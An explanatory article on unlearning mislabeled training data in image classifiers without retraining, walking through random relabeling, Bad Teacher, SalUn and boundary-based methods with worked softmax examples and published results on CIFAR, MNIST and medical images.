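# Unlearning mislabeled training data without retraining: confusion-based methods, the new errors they can cause, and the alternatives

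## Mislabeled data and what it means to unlearn it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that a chosen part of its training data no longer influences it, without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law motivated much of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for the deletion of their data, but a model can retain traces of data that its developers have already erased. Developers also use unlearning to repair models when they find after training that some examples were mislabeled. One family of repair methods, confusion-based unlearning, trains the model a little further on the flagged examples with wrong or random labels, so that it loses what it learned from them.

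Suppose a classifier sorts small photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include cat, dog and truck. (CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels.) After training the model, the developers discover that some cat photographs in the training data were labeled "dog". Each of those photographs has a true label, "cat", and a given label, "dog". The developers could now want several different things from the model, and these are easy to confuse.

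### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier works on features, which are numbers that describe the input. In the simplest case, these are the pixel values. A deep network uses many layers to turn the pixels into features that respond to edges, textures and shapes. The last layer then computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, as a weighted sum of the features $x$ plus a constant: $o_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ for class $j$.

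Logits can be negative and don't have to add up to any particular number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has a worked example with logits of 2.2, 1.0 and 0.3. If these were a model's logits for cat, dog and truck on a photograph of a cat (ignoring the other seven classes), the probabilities would be 69%, 21% and 10%, and the model would predict "cat".

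Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the given label, whether or not that label is correct. Here, the loss is 0.37 if the given label is "cat" and 1.57 if it is "dog".

Gradient descent then changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For cross-entropy with softmax, the gradient at each logit is simply the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. With the label "dog", that makes +0.69 for cat, +0.10 for truck and −0.79 for dog. Descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes the dog logit up and the cat logit down. A step of size 1 taken directly on the logits would bring cat to 1.51 and dog to 1.79, and the prediction would flip. (Real training takes much smaller steps, and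 takes them on the weights, which every other image also passes through.)

Fine-tuning continues the same process from weights that earlier training has already made useful, so it uses a small learning rate, the number that sets the size of each step (Dive into Deep Learning, *Fine-Tuning*). The textbook's example gives the network a new output layer because the classes change, whereas unlearning usually keeps both the classes and the output layer. Unlearning is also short. In *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026), which compared five unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, the original model trained for 200 passes through the data and each unlearning method ran for ten.

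### How a network comes to memorize a wrong label

A network trained on thousands of correctly labeled cats will usually generalize, meaning that it recognizes new cats. But if some cats in the training set were mislabeled "dog", the same network can learn to predict "dog" for those particular cats, because it has enough capacity to treat them as exceptions. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts early experiments showing that standard networks can fit an entire training set even with random labels, which leave nothing to generalize from.

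Vitaly Feldman's definition of memorization, which *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) uses, makes this precise. A training procedure memorizes an example if models trained with the example are much more likely to predict its label than models trained without it. The mislabeled cat fits this definition well, because the model predicts "dog" with the photograph in the training set and would probably predict "cat" without it.

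A network often classifies a mislabeled cat correctly early in training and learns the wrong label later. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, it predicted the true label for many of the mislabeled images, but later it learned the wrong labels. This happens because the "probability minus target" term above changes during training. At the start, the term is about the same size for every example, and since most labels are correct, the summed gradients move the network toward predicting the true labels. As the model fits the correctly labeled examples, their terms shrink toward zero. The terms for the mislabeled examples grow, because the model now confidently predicts "cat" where the target is "dog", and they eventually dominate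 the updates. Liu and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs in a simple linear classifier, provided the data have enough dimensions for the classifier to fit each wrong label separately.

This order does not always hold. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), using the whole training set to compute each update. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the correct ones, and a small network trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly.

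Liu and Lu also found something more relevant to repair: even with 80% of the labels wrong, the networks had learned the rule of addition. This wasn't apparent from their outputs, but when Liu and Lu kept only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on unseen sums became nearly perfect. Unlike recognizing cats, addition has an exact rule, so this result is only suggestive. But it does show that a model can predict the wrong label and still contain what it needs to predict the right one.

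Memorizing exceptions also lowers accuracy on examples outside the training set. In *SAP*, Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in a toy problem with points on two spirals. The network's boundary between the classes became rough where it bent around the mislabeled points, and test accuracy fell by 4.8%.

### Kinds of label noise

Researchers call wrong labels "label noise" and describe it by the probability that an example with true label $i$ is given label $j$.

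Under symmetric noise, every wrong label is equally likely. If 18% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, a picture of a cat has a 2% chance of getting each of the nine wrong labels, so "truck" is as likely as "dog". Under asymmetric noise, the probability depends on the true class and the wrong one, so cats are labeled "dog" much more often than "truck". Instance-dependent noise also depends on the picture, so a blurred photograph of a cat with a long muzzle is much more likely to be labeled "dog" than a sharp photograph of a tabby.

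In open-set noise, the true class is not among the dataset's labels, as when a photograph of a fox is labeled "dog" in a dataset with no fox class. Unlike the mislabeled cats, the fox cannot be given a correct label.

People's labeling mistakes are not symmetric, though many experiments use symmetric noise, which is the easiest kind to simulate. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers for each image. With one worker's label per image, about 17% to 18% of the labels were wrong, and a majority vote of the three reduced that to 9%. The workers mostly mistook animals for other animals, and trucks for automobiles. Other mistakes were rarer and spread fairly evenly. Statistical tests also showed that the errors depended on the image and not only on its class.

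So a cat labeled "dog" is a typical error. The mislabeled cats are probably not a representative sample of cats, and likely include many that look like dogs.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

The forget set is the training examples that the developers flag for removal, here the photographs they believe to be mislabeled. The retain set is the rest of the training data, and it may still contain errors that nobody has found. The retrained model is what the developers would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Most work on unlearning uses it as the standard of comparison.

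The objection to retraining is the time it takes. On Food-101N, a collection of about 310,000 food photographs with an estimated 20% of labels wrong, Santana and Cordeiro needed 422 minutes to retrain and 41 minutes for random relabeling, the confusion-based method that draws new labels at random. Seven hours on a single graphics card is manageable. The objection is stronger for larger models, and when checks of the data keep turning up errors, because each new batch of errors requires another full training run.

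The retrained model is also an imperfect standard for judging repair. If the developers missed some of the mislabeled cats, those cats stay in the retain set and the retrained model learns from them again. Retraining can also lower accuracy when the noise is open-set. Santana and Cordeiro replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images with images of other things under arbitrary labels. The model trained on this mixture reached 95.11% accuracy, while the model retrained without the foreign images reached only 90.98%, so a method that imitated the retrained model perfectly would have made this classifier worse. They suggest that the foreign images had helped the network learn useful features despite their meaningless labels.

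### Three goals for one flagged cat

The developers might want the model to stop predicting "dog" for the flagged photograph. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) argues that the meaning of "forgetting" depends on the application, and adopts this goal for removing biases. In that application the given labels reflect unwanted behavior, so success means the highest possible error against those labels on the forget set. Any answer other than "dog" counts equally as an error, whether it is "cat" or "truck".

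They might instead want the prediction of a model retrained without the photograph. That prediction will probably be "cat", because the retrained model has learned from other cats. But if the picture looks enough like a dog, the prediction will be "dog", and "dog" is then the correct outcome.

Or they might want "cat". Schoepf and colleagues call this "healing", and they distinguish it from merely avoiding the wrong label.

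If a cat image was mislabeled "dog", getting the model to predict "cat" also stops it from predicting "dog". Stopping it from predicting "dog" guarantees that it predicts "cat" only when there are two classes. With ten classes, it could instead predict any of the eight other wrong ones.

Privacy-oriented unlearning aims to make a model predict as if it had never seen the deleted pictures. There is usually nothing wrong with the data, but the person they describe wants them removed. To test whether an outsider can tell that the model once used the data, researchers run a membership inference attack, in which an attacker looks at the model's loss on an example and guesses whether the example was unlearned or never used in training. An accuracy of 50% is chance, meaning the attacker can't distinguish the two. Unlearning also fails if the model does much worse on the deleted pictures than on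 comparable new ones, because the difference reveals which pictures were deleted.

Corrective unlearning aims to make a model predict "cat" for a cat photograph that was mislabeled "dog". *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and set out how the task differs from unlearning for privacy. Removing bad data should raise accuracy, whereas removing good data tends to lower it, a loss that developers bound by privacy law accept. In corrective unlearning, a detectable trace of the photograph does no harm if the predictions are right. The developers may also keep the photograph and use it again under its true label, which would defeat the purpose of a deletion request. Goel and colleagues therefore measure success by accuracy against true labels on new images from the affected classes. For cats labeled "dog", the test covers cats and dogs in general,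 not only the flagged pictures. They also check that accuracy on the remaining classes holds up.

When the developers have found every error and the retrained model is accurate, the two aims nearly coincide. A method can still do well at one and badly at the other, and Kurmanji and colleagues found examples in both directions. To test correction, they used a five-class dataset with 100 training images per class and swapped the labels of 50 images in one class with those of 50 in another. These 100 images made up the forget set. To test privacy, they had the model forget correctly labeled images from part of one class in CIFAR-10. The results below are averages over three runs with ResNet, a common type of image network.

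| Model | Test error on the two confused classes | Mistakes between those two classes | Accuracy of the membership attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, before unlearning | 56.0% | 92.0 | 65.3% |
| Retrained | 24.0% | 18.3 | 54.0% |
| EU-k | 47.0% | 63.3 | 53.0% |
| SCRUB | 19.0% | 19.7 | 78.0% |
| Bad Teacher | 47.3% | 27.0 | 59.7% |

EU-k freezes the early layers of the network and trains the rest from scratch on the retain set. It limited the attack to about the same accuracy as retraining did, but most of the confusion between the two classes remained. One plausible reason is that the frozen layers had learned from the swapped labels.

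SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. It cleared up the confusion as well as retraining did. In the privacy test, though, the attacker did better against SCRUB than against the original model, because the error on the forgotten images had become conspicuously high. Kurmanji and colleagues fixed this by rewinding to an earlier saved version of the model, where the error looked about right, which lowered the attack's success rate to 58.7%. On a second type of network, the attack on SCRUB reached only 54.3% without any rewinding.

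Bad Teacher trains the model to copy the outputs of a network with random weights on the forget set. Goel and colleagues also found that it corrected poorly, which they attribute to a conflict between random outputs and the goal of correction. In the table, mistakes between the two confused classes fell from 92 to 27, not far from the retrained model's 18, so Bad Teacher did rather well at dropping the wrong label. But the model still misclassified 47% of the test images from those classes, and most of these mistakes must have gone to the three classes that were not part of the original mix-up.

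## Random relabeling step by step

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposed random relabeling as a way to comply with deletion requests under European privacy law. The goal was to "muddy the model's understanding of the sensitive data" until the model retained nothing meaningful about it.

Graves and colleagues called the relabeling method "Unlearning". They used "Amnesiac Unlearning" for a different method, which records the weight changes from each training batch and, to delete data, subtracts the changes from the batches that contained it. Later papers used the name "Amnesiac" for relabeling, and that is usually what it means in their tables of results.

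### The algorithm

The developers start with the trained model, the forget set and the retain set. They also choose a learning rate and a number of passes through the data. Suppose they have found 500 cats labeled "dog" among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then do the following:

1. Draw a replacement label for each of the 500 photographs, at random from the nine classes other than "dog".
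2. Put the photographs back among the other 49,500 images, which keep their given labels.
3. Fine-tune the trained model on this mixture with the usual cross-entropy loss.
4. Stop after a few passes.

To make a model forget an entire class, Graves and colleagues gave each image in it one replacement label. To make it forget a few selected examples, they replaced each one with a small number of copies that had random incorrect labels. The copies give those examples more influence in each training pass.

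Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write the loss as a sum of two averages:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} \ell(f_\theta(x), \tilde{y}) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss. The given label is $y$, and the replacement label is $\tilde{y}$. Minimizing the first average trains the model to predict the replacement labels, and minimizing the second keeps it accurate on the retain set.

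The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The four steps above imply a value for it. If every image in the mixture counts equally, $\lambda$ equals the size of the retain set divided by the size of the forget set, which is 99 in the example. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would give each relabeled cat as much weight as 99 of the other photographs.

Relabeling works fast. When Graves and colleagues used it to make a network forget one class of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, accuracy on that class fell close to zero within two passes. When they instead continued training with the class left out, the network still recognized about 40% of the class's images after ten passes. Leaving examples out doesn't directly train the model to change its answers for them, whereas giving them wrong labels does.

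### How a new label displaces the old one

*Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect by noting that a model learns from the picture and the label together, so changing the label changes what it learns.

Suppose the model has memorized one of the mislabeled cats and assigns it probabilities of 90% for dog, 7% for cat and 1% for truck, with the remaining 2% spread over the other seven classes. The replacement label is randomly chosen as "truck". The gradient for each logit is its probability minus its target, which gives +0.90 for dog, +0.07 for cat and −0.99 for truck, so gradient descent lowers the dog logit sharply and raises the truck logit.

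If the replacement label had been "cat", the gradient at the dog logit would still have been +0.90. This gradient depends only on how much probability the model gives to "dog" and on "dog" no longer being the target. Random labels are therefore enough for forgetting, since any other label starts to push the model away from "dog" equally well and the choice only affects where the probability goes.

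The table follows the same photograph through four steps of size 1 taken directly on the logits, with "truck" as the label throughout.

| Steps taken | Dog | Cat | Truck | Other seven classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 77% | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 54% | 18% | 22% | 6% |
| 3 | 31% | 15% | 48% | 6% |
| 4 | 19% | 11% | 66% | 5% |

At first "cat" gains too, because it was the runner-up and "dog" is giving up probability. Then "truck" overtakes it, and with more steps "truck" would approach 100%. Nothing in the loss tells training to stop once "dog" is gone. (The table leaves out the correctly labeled cats in the retain set, which pull this photograph toward "cat" through the shared weights.)

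Relabeling does not fully erase what the network knew. After Habbati and colleagues used it to make networks forget a whole class of CIFAR-10, they could still recognize that class from the networks' internal features about 52 percentage points more often than with a retrained model. About 92% of the squared gradient from the forget set fell on the last layers, which suggests that relabeling mostly changes how the network turns features into answers. Keeping the features is a failure if the aim is deletion, but it probably helps with the mislabeled cats, since the model will need its cat features to classify them correctly.

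### When to stop

The number of passes matters a great deal, but the developers have little guidance in choosing it. In experiments with correctly labeled images, He and colleagues found that accuracy on the forget set fell to the retrained model's level and then kept falling, which is over-forgetting. They attribute this to a conflict between the replacement labels and the rest of the data, which makes the model learn the relabeled images as exceptions and memorize them even more firmly.

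The usual remedy is to stop when the two models match. But this requires knowing how accurate the retrained model would be, and developers use unlearning to avoid training that model. Without that figure, they may run extra passes to be safe. When He and colleagues increased the number of passes from 5 to 20 and kept the other settings the same, the relabeling methods over-forgot badly.

Forget-set accuracy is even less useful when the data is mislabeled. The retrained model's accuracy against the given labels is already near zero, and any answer other than "dog" is counted as wrong, so the developers have to look at the predictions themselves.

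### Variants

Graves and colleagues drew each new label at random from every class except the given one. Santana and Cordeiro drew from all the classes, so some examples get their old label back. With ten classes, about 50 of the 500 cats would still be labeled "dog" during fine-tuning.

**With or without the retain set.** *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes random relabeling as fine-tuning on the relabeled forget set alone. This takes less compute, but it is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to zero, so the loss has no term to preserve the model's other answers. Santana and Cordeiro included the retain set, as Graves and colleagues had.

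**One copy for each remaining class.** Li and Ghosh (2023), in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, use all the other labels instead of drawing one at random. To remove one example from a ten-class model, they train the model on a single batch of nine copies of the example, one for each class except the given one. They reason that the nine other labels together counteract the old one. The basic method doesn't use the retain set, so the time per removal doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

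Li and Ghosh tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After 100 removals, test accuracy was unchanged at 99.02%. After 600 removals (1% of the training set), it fell to 97.03%, compared with 99.13% for retraining. The result depended heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With AdaDelta, accuracy held up through 400 removals. With Adam, a very common choice, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing at every learning rate they tried. They suggest retraining from scratch after a set number of removals, or adding back some training data from the class of the removed example.

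Of the nine copies of a mislabeled cat, one is labeled "cat" and the other eight have new wrong labels. Averaged together, they act like one example with a target of 1/9 for every class except dog. In the photograph above, where cat started at 7% and truck at 1%, the first step would raise the truck logit by 0.10 and the cat logit by only 0.04. The loss pulls all nine classes toward the same 11%, so it removes any lead "cat" had over the other eight.

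**Soft targets from an untrained network.** Bad Teacher replaces the random label with a set of probabilities. In the tests by Kurmanji and colleagues, this method dropped the wrong label but corrected poorly. *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2023) describes its three networks. The "student" begins as a copy of the trained model and is the only one that changes. On the forget set, it learns to imitate an "incompetent teacher", a network with random weights. On the retain set, it learns to imitate a "competent teacher", the original model.

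The loss for one image is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities $s_i$ are from the teacher's probabilities $t_i$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S) = \sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

Its gradient with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Chundawat and colleagues needed only one pass over the whole forget set and 30% of the retain set.

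An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, whatever the picture shows. The student therefore learns to be unsure about the flagged cats, whereas random relabeling would teach it to be confident in a wrong label. Chundawat and colleagues wanted this for privacy, since confident errors on the deleted examples would reveal that they had been deleted. The method is weak as a repair because the target favors "cat" no more than "truck". The competent teacher is also the original model, which learned from the mislabeled cats. If it gives ordinary cats too much probability for "dog", the student learns to keep doing so.

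SalUn ("saliency unlearning") changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. Papers disagree about how it works. Santana and Cordeiro say it uses gradient ascent on the most sensitive weights to raise the loss on the given labels, and trains the remaining weights on the retain set. If that were right, SalUn would not assign replacement labels.

The method's own paper settles the matter. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, give each forget-set image a random label different from its given one and minimize the combined loss shown earlier. Before that, they compute the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, with the given labels, and look at its size for each weight. Weights at or above a threshold may change and the rest stay frozen:

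$$m_i = 1 \text{ if } \left|\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial \theta_i}\right| \ge \gamma, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

By default, the threshold $\gamma$ is the median, so half of the weights can change. Training then updates this half for ten passes, using both parts of the loss.

The mix-up probably comes from the loss $\ell_f$, which Fan and colleagues took from gradient ascent. They use it only to choose the weights, and because the formula takes the absolute value, the choice is the same for ascent and descent. He and colleagues also state that SalUn uses the same loss as random relabeling. Even Santana and Cordeiro group SalUn with the relabeling methods elsewhere in their paper.

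It is less clear how much the choice of weights contributes. Fan and colleagues had models forget a random, correctly labeled 10% of CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 93.9% with SalUn, 92.8% with plain relabeling, and 94.3% with retraining. When the models had to forget 50%, plain relabeling was more accurate than SalUn, at 91.3% versus 89.3%. SalUn was still closer to the retrained model on an average of four measures, mainly because it did much better on membership inference.

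Habbati and colleagues later compared SalUn's selection with a random selection of the same size and with no selection, keeping everything else fixed. The forgotten class could be recovered equally well from the internal features in all three cases. This counts against the idea that SalUn finds the weights where the unwanted knowledge is stored, though it doesn't rule out a benefit for accuracy.

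### The odds for a cat labeled "dog"

Suppose there are $k$ classes, the given label is wrong, and a new label is drawn at random. If the draw excludes the given label, the example gets its true label with probability $1/(k-1)$ and a different wrong label with probability $(k-2)/(k-1)$. If the draw includes all the classes, the example keeps its old wrong label with probability $1/k$, gets its true label with probability $1/k$, and gets a different wrong label with probability $(k-2)/k$.

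| Number of classes | Labels in the draw | Stays "dog" | Becomes "cat" | Becomes a new error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | All but "dog" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | All | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | All but "dog" | 0% | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| 10 | All | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 100 | All but "dog" | 0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | All | 1% | 1% | 98% |

With only two classes, cats and dogs, randomly relabeling a mislabeled example always corrects it if the given label is excluded, because only the correct label is left. If both classes are allowed, each example has a 50% chance of keeping its wrong label, so about half the errors remain.

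With ten classes, the new label is right 1 time in 9 if the draw excludes "dog". Of the 500 mislabeled cats, about 56 would become "cat" and 444 would get a new wrong label. If the draw includes "dog", about 50 would stay "dog", 50 would become "cat" and 400 would get a new wrong label. Including "dog" creates fewer new errors only because it keeps some of the old ones. Either way, roughly 450 of the 500 labels would still be wrong.

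Drawing several labels for each photograph doesn't raise the average share of correct labels. With three copies and independent draws, there is about a 30% chance that at least one copy is labeled "cat", but on average eight labels in nine are still wrong. An image from outside the dataset's classes, like the fox labeled "dog", can't get a correct label in any version.

What relabeling does change is the pattern of the errors. At the start all 500 wrong labels said "dog", which taught the model one consistent mistake. Afterward, if "dog" was out of the draw, about 56 cats fall to each of the eight other wrong classes. (Developers can also choose the wrong class by its similarity to the example, which concentrates the errors again.)

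These odds describe the labels, and the model's predictions can be more accurate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, so in the example 4,500 still carry the label "cat" and about 56 carry "truck". Liu and colleagues showed that networks trained from scratch tend to follow the majority before they memorize exceptions. If fine-tuning works similarly, a short run could move many of the flagged cats to "cat" because the scattered labels largely cancel out, and a longer run would then teach the model the individual wrong answers. Experiments on mislabeled data are needed to measure how often this happens.

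### When the given label was right

Random relabeling came from privacy work, where the example to be deleted may already have the correct label. Suppose someone asks a company to delete a photograph of their cat, which is labeled "cat". Every other label is false, so a random draw that excludes the given label always produces an error. Having only two classes, such as cat and dog, is ideal for repairing mislabeled data but is the worst case here, because every deleted cat photograph is relabeled "dog".

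Graves and colleagues intended this, since they wanted the model to perform poorly on the deleted data. But a model retrained without the deleted pictures would still classify many of them correctly. Chundawat and colleagues give the example of a model that has to forget pictures of Boeing aircraft. If it then calls them animals instead of aeroplanes, it has only learned to be "consistently incorrect".

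This happened with brain recordings from a dataset on epileptic seizures. Before unlearning, the network was 98% accurate on the 50 recordings it had to forget. A retrained network got 70% of them right, and Bad Teacher came close with 74%. Random relabeling brought accuracy down to 30%.

Careful tuning can hide the damage from random relabeling without removing it. He et al. tuned the method on CIFAR-100 until its accuracy on the forgotten images was 75.7%, almost the same as the retrained model's 75.3%. But a membership inference attack classified 55% of the forgotten images as training data when run on the retrained model and only 7% when run on the relabeled one, so after relabeling the forgotten images no longer looked like ordinary unseen ones.

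## Replacing the label with a chosen wrong class

Developers can replace the label with the wrong class that the model already ranks closest for that picture, instead of drawing one at random. This is nearer to how a retrained model behaves. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, retrained a classifier without one of its classes and tested it on pictures from the missing class. The classifier assigned most of them to a few specific classes, usually near the edge of the new class, where the model is unsure.

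That edge, called the decision boundary, consists of the inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score. Chen and colleagues proposed two methods that move it, Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding. They designed both to make a model forget a whole class of correctly labeled pictures, but the methods can run on any forget set.

### Boundary Shrink

For the 500 cats labeled "dog", Boundary Shrink would go as follows:

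1. For each photograph, compute how the loss on the given label, "dog", changes with each pixel.
2. Change every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises that loss.
3. Run the original model on the altered photograph and take its prediction as the replacement label.
4. Discard the altered photograph, attach the new label to the unaltered one, and fine-tune the model on the relabeled forget set.

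In symbols, with $\epsilon$ for the size of the pixel change and $\theta$ for the original weights, steps 2 and 3 are:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big), \qquad \tilde{y} = \arg\max_k f_\theta(x')_k$$

Attackers use the same method to fool image classifiers, but they keep the change too small for people to notice. Chen and colleagues don't need to hide the change, so they take one large step, which is fast. But one step isn't guaranteed to change the model's prediction. If the model still predicts "dog" for the altered photograph, the photograph gets its old label back.

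The fine-tuning ran for ten passes at a very low learning rate (0.00001) and did not use the retain set.

Other methods find a near class without altering the image. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) describes *pseudo-labeling*, which picks the class with the highest predicted probability after excluding the classes to be forgotten. DUCK instead moves the features of each flagged image toward the average features of the nearest wrong class.

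### The case for a near class

Chen and colleagues argue that random labels shift the boundaries of the other classes at random, which lowers accuracy. The label of a nearby class should move only the boundary between that class and the given class. They also found that random relabeling left the model unusually uncertain about the forgotten pictures, which could let an attacker identify them. After Boundary Shrink, the uncertainty was closer to the retrained model's.

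*Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) similarly argues that relabeling a picture of a cat as "car", for example, can produce a gradient that points in a very different direction from the original label's, so the model may forget things it should have kept.

The photograph from the previous section, which started at 90% dog, 7% cat and 1% truck, shows another advantage. Two steps toward "cat" would bring "cat" to 61%, whereas "truck" needed four steps to get about as far. A near label changes the answer with less training, so there is less time for side effects. (It is still only one label, and *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) objects that a single label gives no guidance on the unrelated classes, a gap that masked targets are meant to fill.)

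### Boundary Expanding

Boundary Expanding labels the whole forget set with a new "shadow" class instead of an existing one, which avoids the search for a near class. In a ten-class network, developers add an eleventh output for the shadow class, fine-tune with the new labels, and then delete that output. The model then predicts whichever of the original ten classes has the highest score. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Expanding was about 30 times faster than retraining, and Boundary Shrink was about 5 times faster.

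This might not stop the model from answering "dog". Training toward the shadow class lowers each of the old logits in proportion to its class's probability. The dog logit therefore falls fastest, but it slows as it approaches the cat logit and, with small steps taken directly on the logits, never drops below it. If the shadow class starts at 1% for the same photograph, four steps of size 1 followed by the deletion leave "dog" at 52% and "cat" at 29%. Any change in the answer has to come from the weights that the pictures share. This happened when Chen and colleagues removed a whole class, and accuracy on new pictures of that class fell from 81% to 7%. It is less clear whether it would happen for a few hundred cats scattered among thousands of real dogs.

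### Conflicting measurements

Chen and colleagues found that Boundary Shrink did the least damage to the other classes, but Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found that it did more damage than random relabeling. Both groups removed one class of CIFAR-10 but used different networks. Ha and colleagues also measured accuracy on the 2% of remaining test images whose features lay closest to the forgotten class. The table gives accuracy on test images from the classes the model was supposed to keep.

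| Model | Chen and colleagues, all images | Ha and colleagues, all images | Ha and colleagues, closest 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84.8% | 94.0% | 57.8% |
| Retrained | 85.7% | 94.7% | 81.1% |
| Random relabeling | 81.8% | 91.4% | 61.7% |
| Boundary Shrink | 83.1% | 87.2% | 54.4% |
| Boundary Expanding | 81.1% | 93.5% | 75.6% |

The closest images are difficult, and the original model classified only 58% of them correctly. Retraining raised this to 81%, presumably because the class they resembled was gone. Of the three unlearning methods, only Boundary Shrink lowered accuracy below 58%, which makes sense if the neighboring classes have to absorb the relabeled images.

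The gap was wider when Ha and colleagues removed ten classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 75.8% to 11.2% with Boundary Shrink and to 17.9% with random relabeling, while Boundary Expanding kept it at 76.3%. But Boundary Expanding was very easy to undo. Ha and colleagues averaged the features of five forgotten images per class, used the result to rebuild the output for that class, and recovered essentially all of the lost accuracy on the forgotten training images. Being this easy to undo is a serious failure when the goal is deletion, but it matters much less when the goal is to repair mislabeled data.

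Leaving out the retain set may explain part of the damage, but probably not all of it. *AMUN* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on original images with labels chosen this way caused catastrophic forgetting (a collapse in what the model had learned) even when the retain set was available. It attributes this to the new labels contradicting what the model has learned about such images. AMUN trains on the altered images with the wrong labels the model already predicts for them, so these labels contradict less of what the model has learned.

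A near class is therefore not reliably gentler than a random one. Much seems to depend on the network and the training settings.

### Relabeling individual images

Mislabeled examples are individual images rather than whole classes. In *Learning to Unlearn*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023) studied how to unlearn individual images, assuming developers have only the trained model and the flagged images, not the retain set. In one task, any answer other than the original label counted as success. In the other, the model had to assign each image a specific, arbitrarily chosen new label.

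Plain fine-tuning on the new labels worked on the flagged images but made the model much less accurate on others. After relabeling 16 images, a CIFAR-10 model's test accuracy fell from 92.6% to 11.8%, barely better than guessing, and its accuracy on the remaining training images fell from 99.6% to 11.75%. The drop was smaller on datasets with more classes. With 16 images relabeled, test accuracy fell from 77.1% to 53.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.0% to 71.6% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With 256 images, it fell to 6.0% on CIFAR-100 and 38.3% on ImageNet.

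Cha and colleagues tried two protections. The first alters copies of each flagged image until the model assigns them to some other class, then trains the model on them with that class as the label. These copies substitute for the missing retain set. With this protection alone, the CIFAR-10 model kept 79.2% test accuracy after relabeling 16 images. The second protection penalizes changes to weights that matter little to the flagged images. Using both raised test accuracy to 84.2%.

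But the penalty often prevented the relabeling. With both protections and 256 ImageNet images, the model gave only 3% of the images their new labels. When any wrong class counted as success, the same method succeeded on 97%. Cha and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that it is easy to push an image across its closest boundary but hard to move it to a particular class far away in the model's features. Their new labels were arbitrary, and they did not compare near classes with far ones.

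In another experiment, they fine-tuned an ImageNet model on the correct labels for 128 photographs it had misclassified, again without protection. Test accuracy fell by 9 points, compared with 18 points when they used 128 ordinary ImageNet images with arbitrary labels. The photographs were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is some indirect evidence that a label does less harm when the picture supports it.

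### Nearby patients

*Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (Nahass, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends Boundary Shrink to medical classifiers, for maintenance tasks such as removing the influence of a camera that a hospital no longer uses. The new method replaces the single large step with a series of progressively smaller steps, and adds random noise to the gradient so that the search is less likely to get stuck. Like Boundary Shrink, it then relabels each image with the wrong class that the search reaches.

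One of their classifiers sorted photographs of eyes into healthy, thyroid eye disease and craniofacial dysmorphology (abnormal development of the face and skull). They made it forget eyes with an opening of at least 12 mm between the lids, a common feature of thyroid eye disease. The original model had classified new photographs of such eyes as thyroid eye disease, but the altered model assigned them to the nearest wrong class. The paper calls this class only "Class 0", so it is unclear whether these patients would have been told they were healthy or had craniofacial dysmorphology.

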